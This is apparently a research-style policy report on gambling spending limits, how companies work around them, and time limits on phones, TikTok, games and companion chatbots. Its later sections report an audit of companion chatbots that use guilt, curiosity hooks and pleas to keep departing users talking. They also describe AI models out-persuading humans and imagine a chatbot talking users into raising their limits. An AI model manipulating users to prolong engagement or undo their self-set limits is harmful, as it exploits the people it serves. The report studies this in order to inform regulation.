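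The GGL plans to make more use of its central data starting in 2027. The data could show how many people reach the limit, how quickly they reach it under the new stakes and whether they return the next month. But they cover only licensed sites, so they can't show whether someone who no longer appears in them has stopped gambling or moved to an offshore site. Linking the data to customers' bank records, with their consent, would come much closer to answering that question.

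## How sellers respond to limits

Companies, like their customers, can respond to a limit, and they have more data and often more money at stake. They can press people to spend more while staying under the limit, persuade them to raise it, or campaign against the rule itself. The evidence on these responses is uneven. A randomized trial has tested the effect of marketing, while company records and court documents show what sellers do but not the effect. The idea that learning software adapts to users' limits is still conjecture.

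### How much revenue a limit removes

A company's incentive to respond depends on how much revenue it stands to lose, which can be estimated from Forrest and McHale's British data. Seven large companies gave them a year of records, to the end of June 2019, for 139,152 accounts, which they weighted to represent about 10.2 million. They ranked accounts by the total amount staked, because ranking by losses would have missed heavy gamblers who finished the year ahead.

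| Accounts, ranked by amount staked | Share of revenue | Average loss in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% | £10,300 |
| Next 4% | 29.5% | £2,030 |
| Next 5% | 12.1% | £660 |
| Next 10% | 10.2% | £280 |
| Next 30% | 10.3% | £94 |
| Bottom 50% | 0.5% | £3 |

The average losses follow from the revenue shares and an overall average of about £275 per account.

If everyone in a group lost the same amount every month, accounts in the top 1% would each lose about £860 a month. A loss limit of £500 a month would save each of them about £360 and cost the companies nearly 16% of their total revenue. A £250 limit would cut revenue by about 27%. A £100 limit, which would also affect the next 4% of accounts, would cut it by about 45%.

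Real losses vary much more from month to month, so a limit would probably remove more than calculated here. A £1,000 limit removes nothing in this calculation, but it would stop someone who usually loses £300 a month from losing £5,000 in a bad one.

To recover the revenue lost to the £500 limit, companies would need the other 99% of accounts to lose an average of £43 a year on top of the £174 they already lose. Hardly any of those customers would come near the limit. But Forrest and McHale doubt that light gamblers could replace much of the revenue from heavy ones. A brewer can sell moderate drinkers a more expensive beer, but a bet is much the same product everywhere, so a betting company has to get people to stake more. Pushing light gamblers to do that would also risk angering the regulator.

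Later events in Britain support their doubts. The Gambling Commission began imposing more and larger penalties in 2017, which totalled £188 million by March 2023. The largest companies started to withdraw from customers with very high stakes and losses, and one reportedly cut high spenders' share of its income from 19% to 5% in three years. The companies had more active accounts and took more bets, but their revenue fell by about 16%. The end of the pandemic lockdowns may explain part of the fall, and nobody had imposed a limit on losses, so this is only observational evidence. Still, the companies don't seem to have easily replaced their heaviest customers.

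### Pressure below the limit

The best evidence that companies can get customers to spend more while staying under a limit comes from a trial of direct marketing, meaning the emails, texts, app notifications and calls that betting companies send to their customers. For *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026), Rockloff, Browne and colleagues recruited Australians who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and were willing to stop receiving these messages. They randomly assigned some participants to opt out of messages from every betting company they used and to send proof, such as a screenshot. The control group kept receiving messages. Everyone answered a short survey every 48 hours for two weeks in August 2023.

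| Average per person | Marketing as usual (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Money staked over two weeks | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | −39% |
| Harms reported per survey, out of 10 | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

The harms were short-term, such as feeling distressed about betting. About half of the participants scored in the moderate-risk or problem gambling range, so the trial included many of the people limits are meant to protect.

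These effects are large, but they are probably overestimates. The researchers excluded another 151 people whom they had told to opt out but who never sent proof. People who contact every company they bet with and save the screenshots are probably more determined to cut back than people who don't, and the control group wasn't screened in a similar way. If the 151 had bet as much as the control group, the reduction in stakes among everyone told to opt out would have been about 15% instead of 39%. If they had bet more, the true effect could be smaller still.

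The participants also reported their own betting and knew that researchers were studying it. The difference in the number of bets shrank over the two weeks, but the differences in money and harm showed no clear change. The researchers hadn't registered an analysis plan in advance, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Co-author Philip Newall was less cautious in public. In the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*, he says the trial is the first to show a causal link between marketing and harm in a real-world setting, and that it undercuts the British government's 2023 argument that no such evidence existed. The trial does provide causal evidence, and marketing probably increases betting, but another team should repeat the trial with everyone included before anyone relies on the 39% figure.

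A spending limit would not reduce marketing's effect on most of these bettors. British betting companies kept 8.7% of stakes in Forrest and McHale's data. At that rate, the average person in the control group would lose about A$35 a month and the average person who opted out about A$21. Marketing could raise people's stakes by more than half and still leave their losses far below a limit of A$500 a month.

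Companies can also encourage customers to try other products. In Forrest and McHale's data, customers who only bet on sports and races lost an average of £135 a year. Those who also played games such as online slots lost £602, or about £50 a month. They held a quarter of the accounts and produced 55% of the revenue. If companies could get one in ten betting-only customers to play games too, and those customers then lost as much as the average customer who does both, revenue would rise by about 10%, roughly two-thirds of what the £500 limit would remove. This overstates what companies could achieve, because people who already do both probably like gambling more.

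Other evidence on marketing is descriptive. In Norwegian interviews for *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder*, a 42-year-old man said that an offer of NOK 3,000 to come back would lead him to gamble NOK 40,000. Companies also pay outside marketers, called affiliates, to send them customers. The NSW Government's *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm* summarizes Australian research that found affiliates have an incentive to promote bets that maximize losses and to target people who could lose a lot. A limit on each customer would make the customers who lose the most less valuable to an affiliate, but affiliates would still have an incentive to find more customers.

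Rockloff and colleagues propose restricting the messages. Regulators could require companies to get a customer's permission before sending any, limit how many they send, or ban offers that expire within hours. These rules would complement a spending limit because they would also protect people who never reach it.

### Getting customers past the limit

When a customer reaches a limit, the company may be able to lift it. Swedish law requires online gambling companies to protect customers from excessive gambling, and in early 2020 the regulator asked each company to explain how it did so. In *What do they say they are doing?*, Lakew and Lindner (2025) scored the plans of 52 companies from 0 to 4 on eight subjects, including monitoring, limits and staff training.

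Many companies planned to contact customers who deposited more than SEK 10,000 (about US$1,000) in a month or set a limit above that amount. But if the customer said they were in control and could afford it, the company often let them go past the limit. Companies typically enforced the limit only when they couldn't reach the customer. Under one plan, which Lakew and Lindner paraphrase to keep the company anonymous, customers could loosen their deposit limits at any time if they agreed to the change.

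This procedure works badly for someone with present bias, because the company asks whether they are in control when they most want to keep playing, and treats a yes as evidence that they are. Fifteen of the companies mentioned checking whether customers could afford their gambling, but usually only after those customers had shown signs of risk.

Companies wrote these plans for a regulator, so actual practice may have been better or worse, and it may have changed since 2020. The plans are good evidence that companies saw nothing wrong with lifting limits this way, since they told the regulator about it. They don't show how many customers got past their limits or how much more those customers lost.

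Most companies make customers wait to raise or remove a limit. For *Analyzing Consumer Protection for Gamblers Across Different Online Gambling Operators*, a researcher asked customer service staff at 50 companies how they handle such requests. Staff at 39 said the customer would have to wait, nearly always for 24 hours. That is enough to stop someone from chasing a loss the same night, but a customer who asks on Friday evening can play with the higher limit on Saturday evening. Paf and the German system both require seven days.

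A waiting period also works better if the company doesn't contact the customer during it. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Materials* (2026) list an allegation that the betting company Penn Sports Interactive contacted someone during a "cool-off" period, which state rules forbid. This is a single allegation, and the contact could have been a mailing-list mistake.

### VIP schemes and account managers

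Many gambling companies give their most valuable customers VIP status, which brings tailored bonuses, gifts, hospitality and sometimes a personal account manager, or host. Hosts who can offer perks such as hockey tickets are well placed to persuade customers to spend more.

Before Britain tightened its rules, one company, the most extreme of nine, took 83% of its deposits from the 2% of its customers who were VIPs, according to the Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*. The regulator estimated that about 3,760 of some 47,000 VIPs, or 8%, were likely to be problem gamblers, which is many times the rate in the general population.

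Since 31 October 2020, British companies have had to check that customers can afford their gambling before making them VIPs, according to the Racing Post's *Gambling Commission issues final warning to industry over VIP schemes*. The Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring* reports 42,349 members at 22 companies before the change and 1,711 at 18 companies afterwards. One scheme accounted for 22,000 of the earlier members, but the median scheme also shrank, from 166 members to about 36. By 2023–24, the total was 1,616.

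The formal rules account for only part of the fall in membership. When the regulator announced them, the Betting and Gaming Council, an industry body, said that its own code of conduct had already cut membership by 70%. The regulator had been pressing the industry to adopt such a code, so the fall still shows that a determined regulator can reduce membership.

Some VIP spending may have moved to other sellers. The Gambling Commission reported that, over the three years to 2023–24, revenue from VIPs fell from £16.5 million to £10.9 million at eight online companies but rose from £19.2 million to £52.4 million at four land-based casinos. The casinos were also recovering from pandemic closures, and the figures don't show whether any online VIPs switched to them. Four companies told the Commission that they had lost some customers to other sellers, possibly including illegal ones, though they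 didn't attribute this only to the VIP rules.

None of the companies reported giving tailored incentives to selected customers outside a VIP scheme. But software can send bigger bonuses to people who lose more without anyone calling them VIPs, as DraftKings' 2023 model reportedly did. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that it cannot monitor whether VIPs are being harmed, so nobody knows whether former VIPs are better off.

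In the United States, the evidence comes mostly from lawsuits. Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program Preyed on Gambling Addict* describes a customer who says she made 446 deposits, almost five a day, in the first three months of 2023, after DraftKings made her a VIP. She deposited more than $208,000 in total and lost over $153,000. She alleges that the company's records made her addiction obvious and that it kept giving her credits and gifts. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show how much she would have lost without a VIP host.

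American courts may not provide much protection. Edelstein (2026) reports in *One Sportsbook Lawsuit Involving DraftKings Tossed, Another Gets Filed* that a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed DraftKings from a similar case because state law doesn't require betting companies to police their customers' habits. Other gamblers sued in a Pennsylvania state court the next day, also over VIP hosts.

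### Software that learns from customers

A recovering gambling addict sued Sky Betting and Gaming in a British court over its use of his data between 2017 and 2019, and the case provides one of the few detailed views of how a gambling company predicts its customers' behaviour. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes some of the "propensity models" disclosed in the case. One estimated how likely customers who bet before matches were to bet during them, so that the marketing team could encourage the most receptive. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games. A third flagged customers with abnormally high activity on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them.

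The first two models supported the kind of cross-selling that can raise customers' losses while keeping them below a limit. The third identified the sort of customers a loss limit would affect. The models predicted behaviour to help staff decide whom to target. The description does not suggest that they accounted for limits or learned from each offer's results, as a contextual bandit would.

In 2025 the High Court ruled that the company had acted unlawfully, because the man's gambling problem had impaired his ability to consent. The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). It held that the test for consent is objective, so a company must show that a customer clearly agreed, and that the agreement was free, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company doesn't have to show what was in the customer's mind. The customer's vulnerability and the company's knowledge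 that he was a problem gambler are both irrelevant to this test.

The judges also found that profiling him for marketing wasn't necessarily unlawful, and sent the case back to the High Court. The company could still lose on other grounds. But under the ruling, the consent rules in British data protection law do little to stop a company from targeting a problem gambler who has ticked the consent boxes. Protection would probably have to come from gambling regulation.

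More adaptive systems already exist outside gambling. *BCRLSP* (2022) describes one that sends app users a series of cash bonuses as long as they keep using the app. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, to adjust each person's bonuses and maximize long-run engagement within a fixed budget. The system considers the whole sequence because a person's response to today's bonus may depend on earlier ones. Its developers tested it on real users and found that it worked.

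Companies sometimes drop personalized promotion systems that work. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) reports on a successful system whose owner lost interest in personalization at the end of 2024. The company went back to offering every customer its biggest discount every day, and had phased out the algorithm by early 2025.

No published study appears to have observed a gambling company's algorithm adjusting to users' spending limits. *AI Personalization and Its Influence on Online Gamblers' Behavior* could not have observed this, because its data don't record any algorithm's decisions. In *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, Pallesen, Fodstad and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has yet published a broad review of how the industry uses AI, and they set out a plan for one. They also cite interviews in which people from the industry saw a risk that AI would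 make games more addictive and marketing more persuasive.

The lack of evidence doesn't mean it isn't happening. Detecting it would require records of which offers the software sent to whom and when. Companies rarely share their data with researchers, and these records are among the most commercially sensitive they have.

An offer engine could learn from players' behavior when monthly limits reset. If heavy players come back on the first of the month, as they seem to have done in Norway, bonuses sent that day would work especially well, and the engine would send more of them then. Each player's losses would stay within the limit, but more players might reach it every month.

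A regulator could test for this by requiring a company to share its log of offers and each customer's limit and losses. The regulator could then compare the bonuses sent to similar customers with £50 and £500 left to lose before reaching their limits, and check whether the pattern changed after a new limit came into force. A stronger test would be to randomly assign customers different dates for their limits to reset and see whether the bonuses followed those dates.

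### Changing the rule

The slowest response is to get the rule changed or keep it from being adopted. Industry opposition helped end compulsory card schemes in Nova Scotia and Tasmania. In Britain, a group of members of parliament wanted to ban VIP schemes, while the House of Lords recommended stricter checks. According to the law firm Wiggin, the regulator chose the second approach and allowed the schemes under tight rules. The industry had been promoting its own code as proof that it could reform, but it is impossible to tell whether this affected the decision. Forrest and McHale suggest that companies may have started dropping some heavy customers partly to show politicians that harsher rules were unnecessary. Horse racing also has a stake in heavy losses, because betting companies pay around 10% of their revenue from British races into a fund that mainly supports prize money. About 60,000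 people, the top 1% of those who bet on horses with the seven companies, produced more than half of these companies' revenue from racing, so strict loss limits would cost the sport a lot of money.

### Using the same data to protect people

The same data can help a company find both its most profitable customers and those who need protection. Pallesen and colleagues describe a study in which Auer and Griffiths trained two models to predict which online casino players would report gambling problems, using records of their bets and deposits. Given one player who reported problems and one who didn't, the better model would rate the first as riskier 73% of the time and the other model would do so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Other research has found that a customer's first seven days of play can help predict later high-risk gambling.

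That is accurate enough to justify mild measures such as stopping promotional messages, where a mistake means only that the customer misses a few bonuses, but not to close accounts automatically. Finding people who have already lost a lot is much easier, because the company only has to add up their losses. Norsk Tipping chose which customers to telephone this way, and its randomized trial of the calls is evidence that a seller can use its records to reduce heavy gambling.

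But Norsk Tipping is a state monopoly, and private companies seem keener to identify people at risk than to help them. Of the 52 Swedish plans that Lakew and Lindner scored, 18 got full marks for identifying and monitoring risk, but only one did for actively reaching out to customers. A few British companies go further and impose deposit or loss limits on their VIPs, and two use algorithms to detect when a VIP starts to play more intensely.

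Britain has also piloted financial risk assessments, which use data from credit reference agencies to spot customers who may be in financial trouble. The law firm Harris Hagan reports that companies were already supporting some, but not all, of these customers. The regulator suggests responding with deposit limits or less marketing. It doesn't want companies to demand bank statements routinely or close accounts automatically, which could push people towards unlicensed sites. The agencies' data sometimes differ, so some customers would get a different result depending on which agency the company used.

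Lakew and Lindner found that companies followed rules most consistently when the rules were explicit. Nearly all the companies' plans covered age checks, for example, but they often responded to vaguer duties with general statements and promises of future improvements. At Sky Betting, customers flagged by the company's software for unusually heavy play could get a better offer. An explicit rule could require companies to stop sending flagged customers bonuses and to call them instead. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing the list of flagged customers with the log of offers.

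## Limits on time and money in feeds, games and companion chatbots

Video feeds are more like the systems that caps are meant to restrain than slot machines are, because they mostly take users' time and adapt to each user. One randomized trial of phone limits also gives better evidence of how limits affect use than any of the gambling trials. There is less evidence on games. Researchers have measured how well companion chatbots delay people who are trying to leave, but there is little evidence on whether a limit would help.

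### A randomized trial of phone limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day before the experiment.

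A randomly chosen group could also use Phone Dashboard to set a daily limit for each app. Any change took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit in the middle of a session. The software gave warnings five minutes and one minute before the limit, then blocked the app. Most people could get extra time that day after a wait randomly set at 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, but a fifth of the group couldn't get any. Anyone could switch the limits off permanently, and about 4% did.

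Setting a limit was optional, but 78% of the group set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group as a whole spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on the six apps than the control group, and the effect faded only slightly over time. If the whole reduction came from the 78%, they saved an average of about 28 minutes a day.

This evidence is much stronger than that from the gambling trials, because enough people set limits for the effect to be visible across the whole group.

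The way the researchers introduced the feature probably contributed a lot to the high uptake. In a survey, they asked people how long they wanted to spend on each app and then encouraged them to set that as their limit. Before the experiment, only 23% had said they were moderately or very interested in limits. Allcott and his co-authors expect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The participants had also volunteered for a study of their phone use. The 22 minutes covers only six apps on one phone, so someone who switched to TikTok or a laptop would appear to have cut back.

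A separate part of the experiment tested whether using less now leads people to use less later. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. A temporary limit might therefore have some lasting benefit, although most of the effect was gone within six weeks of the payments ending.

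Allcott and his co-authors used these results in an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day if they had no self-control problems. That is more than twice the 22-minute effect of the limits, because in the model each day of lower use also weakens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, so it is less certain than the 22-minute figure.

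People also vary widely around this average. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Like a single spending limit, a single time limit for everyone would ignore differences between users.

The benefits were modest. People with access to limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones, but their overall well-being didn't improve significantly. The brief estimates that overuse cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks, far less than a typical problem gambler loses in one session. But the study included no one under 18, and apps have changed since 2020, particularly with the spread of short videos.

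### TikTok's 60-minute prompt for teenagers

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. According to Fortune (2023), teenagers who reach it can enter a passcode and keep watching. For children under 13, a parent has to set or enter the code, which allows another 30 minutes. The limit is therefore soft for teenagers and somewhat harder for younger children, as long as they don't know the code.

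The best evidence on the effect of TikTok's prompts comes from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes redacted parts of the complaint that officials accidentally revealed in 2024. In TikTok's experiment, the prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%. A hard 60-minute limit would have brought the average on those accounts to 60 minutes or less.

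According to the complaint, the first measure of success TikTok listed for the feature was better public trust through media coverage, and lower use wasn't on the list. The company also allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' trial would have crossed that threshold. An executive allegedly approved the feature only on condition that it had little effect on the company's core metrics.

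If this account is accurate, TikTok was prepared to weaken a limit if it reduced use too much. Gambling companies have a similar incentive, but the evidence about them rarely includes such an explicit plan. TikTok says the complaint uses misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context. That objection applies more to the company's motives than to the size of the effect, since the complaint takes the 1.5-minute drop from TikTok's own experiment. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports the same small drop.

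In February 2026, the European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok's time-management tools. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes them as easy to dismiss. The Commission doubted that they helped users control how much they watched. It also doubted the value of parental controls, because parents need time and skill to set them up. It wants TikTok to change the product itself, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting its recommender system.

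These findings are preliminary, and TikTok calls them false and has promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A fine could reach 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. In July the Commission made similar demands of Meta (Euronews, 2026, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*). European regulators are therefore now trying both stronger limits and changes to the system that chooses the content.

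### Hard stops, waits and reminders

Allcott and colleagues' trial randomly varied how long people had to wait for more time after reaching a limit. Some could get more immediately and others couldn't get any, so the trial could show how much a limit's hardness matters, but the researchers left that comparison for a separate paper. The 16% reduction is therefore an average over limits of very different strength.

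Other research supports harder limits. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, cites a systematic review in which tools that locked people out worked better than notifications. But the lockouts often frustrated users, and people can uninstall a voluntary tool that frustrates them.

Softer tools can still have large effects if they interrupt people at the right moment. The app One Sec makes people wait briefly before another app opens and gives them the option not to open it. The same paper reports that, in a six-week field experiment with 280 participants, the number of times people actually opened their apps fell by 57%. Time spent may have fallen by less, since people who wait to get in may stay longer. TikTok's passcode also interrupts users, but it had little effect, which could be because it appears only after an hour of watching or because it mostly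 applies to teenagers who never asked for it.

Reminders tend to wear off. *Before You Scroll Again* cites a study of smartwatch prompts in which screen time fell at first but the effect diminished over two weeks. People also disable reminders. In *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, 252 of the 472 people who checked in daily with a self-control app had turned off its reminders or set the threshold too high to trigger them. Those high thresholds resemble the £50,000 deposit limits that some bettors set.

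A German trial of Wellspent, an iPhone app that lets people tailor its interventions to their own goals, had better results. Screen time on each person's most problematic app fell by about 29 minutes a day, according to *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026). But the trial had only 70 participants, fewer than planned, and found no significant reduction in overall problematic social media use. It shows that an app can help motivated people in the short term.

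Whether people choose their own target also seems to matter. ScienceAlert describes a 35-day experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues in which 149 volunteers tried to reduce their smartphone use. On average, use fell further among those who picked their own goal. In a series of studies reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), researchers instead told young adults to limit their social media use, generally to 30 minutes a day. Participants found this hard, and a later study relaxed the limit to 60 minutes and added daily reminders. These experiments test whether people are willing to follow a target, whereas a hard limit would stop them whether or not they wanted to comply.

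Limits can even increase use. The newsletter article *Are screen time limits backfiring?* summarizes experiments in which people divided their time between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest, and paid work transcribing text. In most cases, people with a time limit spent longer on the fun activity than people without one, even though it cost them money. Half of the participants in one experiment thought the limit was making them spend less time. Some people may treat a limit as an allowance to use up, as Deloitte assumed in one of its Tasmanian scenarios. The experiments lasted minutes, so they don't overturn the results of the 12-week phone trial, but they are a good reason to measure use instead of asking people whether a limit helps.

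### China's limits on playing and spending

China has the strictest national limits on video games. From late 2019, companies could let minors play for at most 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, but not between 10 pm and 8 am. In 2021, the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 pm, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, studied more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion Chinese accounts. After the 2019 rule, which was meant to reduce heavy play, an account became 1.14 times as likely to show it in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything less than a doubling as too small to matter in practice, so they don't claim that the rule made things worse.

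The records didn't identify which players were minors, so the result is much less informative about them. If a fifth of heavy players were under 18 and the rule halved their number, heavy play overall would fall by 10%, and a modest increase among adults could hide that. The study also covers only the 2019 rule and one part of the industry. It is reasonable evidence against a dramatic fall in heavy gaming, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit for children.

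Enforcement depends on identity checks, as it does for gaming machines, and a child who plays on a parent's account is treated as an adult. Children also have more reason to borrow an account under a rule that allows three hours in an ordinary week than under a limit few players would notice.

The 2019 rules limit spending too. Children under eight can't pay for anything in a game, those aged eight to 15 can spend up to 200 yuan (about US$28) a month, and those aged 16 and 17 can spend up to 400 yuan. The caps apply to each company separately, so a 12-year-old who plays games from five companies can spend up to 1,000 yuan a month.

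These caps also cover loot boxes, which are packs of random virtual items that players buy unseen. In one way, a spending cap suits loot boxes better than slot machines, because players usually can't turn their prizes back into money. They have no winnings to stake again, so a limit on payments is also a limit on losses. This advantage disappears in games where players can sell their items. Zendle and colleagues measured playing time, so their study can't show whether the spending caps reduced purchases.

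### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

A companion chatbot is software that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. Unlike a feed, it can respond directly when someone tries to stop, and a farewell signals that the user is about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often people say goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations.

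The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. For each app, they had an AI model play the user in 200 conversations, exchanging four messages with the chatbot and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

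The audit can't show why the replies differed. A company may have written instructions to keep users talking, the software may have learned to do so because it worked, or the software may have been imitating clingy fictional characters. Several of the apps also let users create their own characters, which may have affected the replies. Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave.

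To measure the effect, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
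| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The hint kept people talking mainly by making them curious. Other replies made people angry enough to write back, often briefly. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time people spent after any of these replies. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed partly to be polite.

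The most effective reply added only 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, or about 9%. Some of that time went on asking what the "one more thing" was and reading the answer. But participants had known the chatbot for just 15 minutes, and people with a long attachment to one might find it harder to leave. The effect could also wear off as people learned to expect the trick. In a further experiment, manipulative replies made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, which gives companies some reason to avoid such replies.

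People who say goodbye are setting their own limit in the moment, and these replies undermine it. A hard time limit would prevent this by ending the session without another message, but it would not help someone who wants to leave after 20 minutes of a 60-minute allowance.

### Reminders and age limits for chatbots

Most rules for chatbots so far rely on reminders. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. Someone who uses the app for two hours every evening would never see the reminder. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users break reminders during long sessions since August 2025. The results from TikTok and the self-control apps suggest that these soft measures will do little by themselves.

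A draft rule that China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 would require more of AI services that imitate human personalities. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and they could not obstruct users who want to leave emotional companion services. The second requirement addresses the behaviour De Freitas and his co-authors found. The draft would also let parents limit how long their children use a service and block their spending on it. These limits are stricter than a reminder because the child can't remove them.

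Character.AI, one of the audited companies, went further in November 2025 and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It phased in the ban with a daily limit that began at two hours. An age ban avoids having to choose the right time limit, but it also blocks harmless conversations and depends on the company knowing who is under 18.

None of these measures caps how long an adult can talk to a companion chatbot. The strongest limits available to adults are those they set on their own phones, which work only until the user turns them off.

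### When software can argue for lifting the limit

Suppose a companion app stops after an hour but lets users ask the chatbot for more time. The chatbot could remind someone of an unfinished story, say that other users find longer sessions helpful, or suggest raising the limit permanently. Swedish betting companies have already let some customers exceed their limits after staff asked whether they were in control of their gambling. A chatbot could have that kind of conversation with every user at almost no cost.

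In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models persuade people to act. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked by text with a canvasser or an AI model for about ten minutes, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more, over three times the increase the canvassers achieved.

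In the same project, AI models changed people's opinions on political questions more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against the AI. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

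Most of the effects faded. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. On political questions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. But this does little to protect a user who can lift a limit immediately, because the persuasion only has to last until the user agrees.

The comparison with a spending or time limit isn't exact. Most people approve of giving a few pence to a well-known charity, whereas someone who set a limit may be on guard against attempts to remove it. But a person who has just run out of time often already wants to continue and may need little persuading. The participants were also paid to take part, whereas in ordinary life many people would close the window.

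Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that AI persuasion had a much weaker effect when people didn't enter a conversation meant to persuade them. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end shifted opinion by 21 points.

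Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong results from studies haven't appeared in the real world. Both are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot could use conversations about other things to gradually talk people into wanting much higher limits, although political opinions may be harder to change than habits.

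A request to lift a limit is different because the user starts the conversation and the limit is its subject, which makes it much closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of hints. If the chatbot can also grant the request, the company is using its most persuasive software at the one point where it benefits immediately from persuading the user.

The simplest protection is to keep the chatbot out of decisions about the limit. A short, fixed message could tell the user when the next period begins, and a higher limit could take effect only after a week, as at Paf. The rule would also have to forbid the chatbot from bringing up the subject during that week. Slowing the chatbot's replies would help less, since the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a trained debater. Limits in the phone's own settings are also safer, because the app can urge users to change them but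 can't change them itself.

### Free services and the price of a minute

Most feeds and many chatbots are free, and a spending cap has no effect on people who spend nothing. A cap can stop a child from buying loot boxes or a lonely adult from paying for repeated upgrades, but the company can still earn money from them through advertising.

How a company charges also affects what it gains from extra time. An advertising-funded feed can show another ad every few minutes. A company that charges a flat monthly fee for a chatbot earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and has to pay for the computing, so it may have its own reasons to limit heavy use. But heavier users may be more likely to renew, and De Freitas and his co-authors note that subscriptions, like advertising and in-app purchases, reward companies for keeping users engaged.

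Users can also get around a time limit by switching to another company's app. TikTok's limit applies only to TikTok, so a teenager could obey it and then spend another hour on Instagram and a third on YouTube. A phone can add up time across apps, much as Germany's central file does for deposits across gambling sites, but it won't count time on a laptop or a second phone. Switching is less dangerous here than in gambling, because someone who moves to an offshore casino can lose any amount of money, while nobody can spend more than 24 hours a day online. The extra hours could still take time from sleep or school.

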